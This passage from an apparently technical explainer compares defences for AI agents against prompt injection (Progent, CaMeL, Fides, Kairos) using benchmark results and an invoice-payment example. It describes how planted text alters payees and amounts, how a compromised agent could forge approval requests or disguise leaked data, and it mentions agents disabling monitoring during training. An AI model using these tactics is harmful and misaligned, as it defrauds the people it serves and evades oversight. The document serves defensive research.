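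Microsoft suggests blocking text that matches certain patterns and limiting the number of tool calls. Patterns may miss a list that the agent has reworded, and a limit does little against a leak that needs only two calls. Microsoft is also working on policies that cover whole sequences. To stop this leak, an enforcer must track what the agent has read.

### Progent: rules on each tool call

Progent, from researchers at UC Berkeley and other universities, checks the name and arguments of every tool call. For the invoice agent, a rule in simplified form might be:

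allow pay when payee in listed_payees and 0 < amount ≤ 500 and memo matches "INV-" followed by six digits

Progent refuses any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call takes precedence over one that allows it. The rules refer only to the current call, so they can restrict what the agent writes in the memo but can't add up the day's payments.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a policy for each task from the user's request. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. Suppose *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, and *P*′ is the proposed replacement. Progent applies the change automatically only if:

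*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A solver, a program that decides logical questions of this kind, tests the condition. Any other change needs approval. A planted instruction may cause the model to propose a new permission, but the solver will still identify it as an expansion.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. Attacks succeeded in 39.9 percent of cases without a defence and 1.0 percent with Progent, and the agent completed about as many of its ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

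These results come from a setting that automatically approved every expansion, to represent a careless user. They therefore measure how well the model writes policies more than how well the solver protects them. The initial policy, with no later changes, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent.

### CaMeL and Fides: rules on where data came from

CaMeL and Fides, like ActPlane, use labels to restrict where data can go, which is called information-flow control. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of CaMeL, describes the original Google DeepMind design, in which a privileged model plans the task and an interpreter carries out the plan. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and returns structured data, such as a name from an email. The interpreter tags this data with its origin and checks the tags against policies before each tool call.

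In the invoice example, the program might read an invoice, extract the payee and amount, and request a payment. Text in the invoice can't add a step to the program, but it can change the amount. A policy could refuse the payment because the amount came from an untrusted source.

Fides, from Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each item as trusted or untrusted and record who may read it. If *S*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, anything made from both *x* and *y* gets the readers:

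*S*(*x*, *y*) = *S*(*x*) ∩ *S*(*y*)

The agent may send the result to a channel with readers *C* only if *C* ⊆ *S*(*x*, *y*). This rule stops the customer-list leak. If only the sales team may read the list, the agent can't post it to a channel that the whole company reads.

Reading untrusted text normally makes everything the agent does afterwards untrusted. To avoid this, Fides stores the text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or query a separate model about it. If that model is restricted to yes or no, the planning model receives a single bit of untrusted information, which leaves little room for a planted instruction.

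Costa and colleagues found 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and none on Fides with its policies switched on. AgentDojo's scoring counted three against Fides, but the team inspected them and judged that none was a real success. However, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Fides completed only 41 to 59 percent of tasks in the benchmark's four areas, compared with 70 to 99 percent for the ordinary agent without policies. Using a stronger model, o1, recovered some of the loss, for example raising the travel result from 41 to 68 percent. Microsoft has since added Fides to its Agent Framework, according to *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

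### Blocked attacks and lost work

Two later studies compared Progent and CaMeL on the same 629 attack cases and 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo. Hempel and colleagues ran one using GPT-4.1, and the other is in *SecureClaw* (2026). Better results have fewer successful attacks and more completed tasks.

| System | Attacks that succeeded (Hempel and colleagues) | Tasks completed without an attack (Hempel and colleagues) | Attacks that succeeded (*SecureClaw*) | Tasks completed without an attack (*SecureClaw*) |
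|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% | – | – |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 0% | 29.9% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | – | – |

CaMeL blocked nearly every attack in both tests but completed far fewer tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this drop as comparatively modest on AgentDojo, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The policies probably explain much of the difference. In reruns for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack with policy checking on, but its usefulness collapsed. With checking off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model.

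Progent's results vary more, from 1.0 to 11.5 percent. The tests used different models and settings, so a company can't assume the best figure applies to its own agent. Both comparisons also come from teams with rival systems.

Kairos has the best balance in the table because it can postpone a decision. If the policy neither clearly allows nor forbids an action, Kairos holds it while the agent continues on a temporary copy of its files. A second model then uses the agent's later actions as evidence to decide. When Hempel and colleagues disabled postponement and refused every unclear action, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 85.1 to 42.7 percent, with no measurable gain in security. But the benchmark simulates its tools, so Kairos received tool names and arguments that it would not have at the edge of a real virtual machine.

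An attacker who can revise the planted text is harder to stop. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rewrite each attack over six rounds, telling it only whether the previous versions had worked. A filter that had blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent let 28 percent of the rewritten ones succeed. Progent held the success rate to 7.7 percent on the same agent, and CaMeL was the most effective defence overall.

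Rules derived from the user's request can also fail when the work is open-ended. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require the agent to discover the next steps, Progent allowed 1.7 percent of attacks, but the agent completed only 6.7 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 53.3 percent without a defence.

### When the document is supposed to give the orders

Information-flow control works best when the user makes the decisions and documents supply only facts. But when a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the invoice supplies part of the decision, namely the payee and amount. In one AgentDojo task, for example, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. If an attacker alters the payee and amount, they still come from the file the user told the agent to use.

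*The LLMbda Calculus* finds that none of four independently designed systems solves this type of case, and treats this as a limit of information-flow control itself. Labels can show that the amount came from an invoice, but not whether the company owes it. Many of Fides's failures on banking tasks had the same cause. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and Fides blocked the payment because the file was untrusted.

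Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much of the action the user leaves to the documents. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, 87.5 percent of the fixed attacks succeeded when the user left the whole action open, as in "do everything on my to-do list", compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent for the two more specific groups. A company can therefore reduce its risk by giving its agent narrower instructions. It can also check an invoice's amount against a purchase order, which gives the enforcer a trusted value that doesn't come from the invoice.

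### Which parts belong inside the enforcer

Progent can run as a library inside the agent, and Microsoft supplies Fides as middleware for its framework, so both can have the usual weakness of an in-process check. The company has to decide which parts of each system to put in the protected enforcer.

Progent needs the least rebuilding because it can also run as a separate proxy, though that version does not cover tools built into the agent. The rules, the program that checks them, the solver and the tools' credentials belong in the enforcer. The model that proposes later policy changes can stay outside because the solver checks each one. The initial policy needs more care because Progent can accept it automatically. If a compromised agent could alter the user's request on its way to the policy-writing model, it could obtain a permissive policy. The enforcer should therefore receive the request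 directly from the user, and people should write the rules that forbid the most dangerous calls.

CaMeL's interpreter, tags, policies and credentials must be inside the isolated environment. The quarantined model can run elsewhere if it has no tools or network access. The planning model is more sensitive, since an adversary who controlled its output could write a false account number directly into the program, and the interpreter would presumably treat it as part of the user's instructions. The interpreter also adds a good deal to the trusted computing base. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the interpreter's restricted form of Python as hard to analyse and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

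For Fides, the enforcer would hold the labels, the policy engine and the hidden variables. This protects more than labels alone, because a compromised agent can't leak the contents of a variable that never enters its memory. But once the agent reads data, the enforcer can't track that data inside the agent's process. Hostile code could encode the customer list so that it no longer resembles the original.

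Applying the strictest label to everything the agent sends afterwards would be the safe response, but Hempel and colleagues estimate that it would put nearly every later action in doubt. They instead match values at the boundary, an approach that assumes the agent doesn't disguise them. Against a fully compromised agent, Kairos guarantees only that every action will pass through the monitor, not that the monitor's decision will be correct. The guarantee doesn't cover virtual machine escapes or covert channels.

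Kairos's second model doesn't need the same protection as the rules because it decides only the cases that the policy leaves open and can't overrule a refusal. An attacker who manipulates it can influence only those open cases.

### Mistakes in the policy

Small errors in a rule can undo it. The company's daily limit allows a payment of *a* dollars if *a* ≤ 500 and *t* + *a* ≤ 2,000, where *t* is the day's total so far, and then adds *a* to *t*. A request for −$1,500 passes both tests and lowers the total by $1,500. Even if the payment service rejects the negative amount, the agent can spend another $1,500 that day. The rule should also require *a* > 0 and change the total only for payments that actually go through.

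Mellafe Zuvic found a similar error in an early version of ScopeGate, which refused amounts above the ceiling by comparing the two numbers. Any such comparison is false for the special value NaN ("not a number"), so ScopeGate allowed a request for NaN dollars. The corrected version accepts only finite amounts within a stated range. A TEE would have run the faulty comparison exactly as written, and attestation would have confirmed that it was the expected code.

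Researchers disagree about who should write the rules. Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy should come from a language model, even indirectly, and that the policy should stay fixed throughout a conversation. Otherwise, the text that corrupts a request might also corrupt the rule. Shi and colleagues reply that people can't write a policy for every task. Writing policies by hand is also error-prone, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026).

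For payments, Mellafe Zuvic's argument is stronger. The company has one kind of task and only a short list of rules, so it has little need for a model to write them. An assistant that does something different every hour can't work that way. Progent's compromise is more reasonable there, because it lets a model narrow the permissions for each task within limits that a person has set.

Changes to the payee list need particular care. Suppliers do change bank accounts, but fraudsters also commonly send emails announcing a new account. If the agent can update the list, the sender of such an email can change the policy through the agent. An employee should instead confirm the new account by calling a phone number the company already has.

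Some policies work for individual actions but are too weak for a series of them. *CaMeLoT* criticises CaMeL's policies for checking only one moment at a time, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, warns that several permitted flows can combine into a harmful one. Costa and colleagues note that Fides could be extended to check the whole history of actions. The enforcer would then have to store that history where the agent can't erase it, as it already does with the daily total.

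### What human approval can catch

No attacks succeeded in Progent's AgentDojo test when a person reviewed every policy and every expansion. Only 6 percent of proposed changes were expansions, so there was little to review. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients. Claude Code users approved nearly all permission requests, which suggests that many real reviewers are less careful.

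Human approval is most useful when it is rare and the approver has information the enforcer lacks. An employee who sees only the payee and amount can do little more than repeat the enforcer's check, but one who knows whether the paper arrived can catch the false $480 invoice.

The enforcer must also write the approval request. If a compromised agent writes it, the agent can describe a $320 payment to the employee while asking the enforcer to allow $500. The employee's answer must reach the enforcer by a route that the agent can't use, or the agent could approve its own request.

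### Whether to spend on policy or hardware

There is a good argument for improving the policy before buying special hardware. Progent's rules blocked most attacks while running on ordinary computers. A TEE by itself would have blocked none of them, because they misled the model and did not tamper with the enforcer. Microsoft points out that an attacker or a model's mistake can make an agent do anything a user could ask of it. Limiting what the agent can do therefore helps against both.

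*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. It recommends designs that prevent untrusted text from triggering any consequential action after the agent reads it. For example, the invoice company could limit its agent to drafting payments and have a fixed program check them against purchase orders before sending them.

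The argument for isolation is that a policy can't constrain an agent that can remove it, and agents have already disabled monitoring during training at OpenAI. Like Omega's results, these benchmarks can't measure how much isolation helps.

An adversary who removes the check or steals the key can empty the account, while one who works within the company's rules can take at most $2,000 a day, and only through a listed supplier that the company can pursue. False invoices are probably much more common than attacks on an enforcer, so a company whose agent can't run code should start with purchase orders and better limits. If the agent can run code, the company should first move the key and the check out of the agent's process, which needs no special hardware. After that, a TEE is worth the expense only if the remaining risk from the kernel or host is greater than the risk from gaps in the policy.
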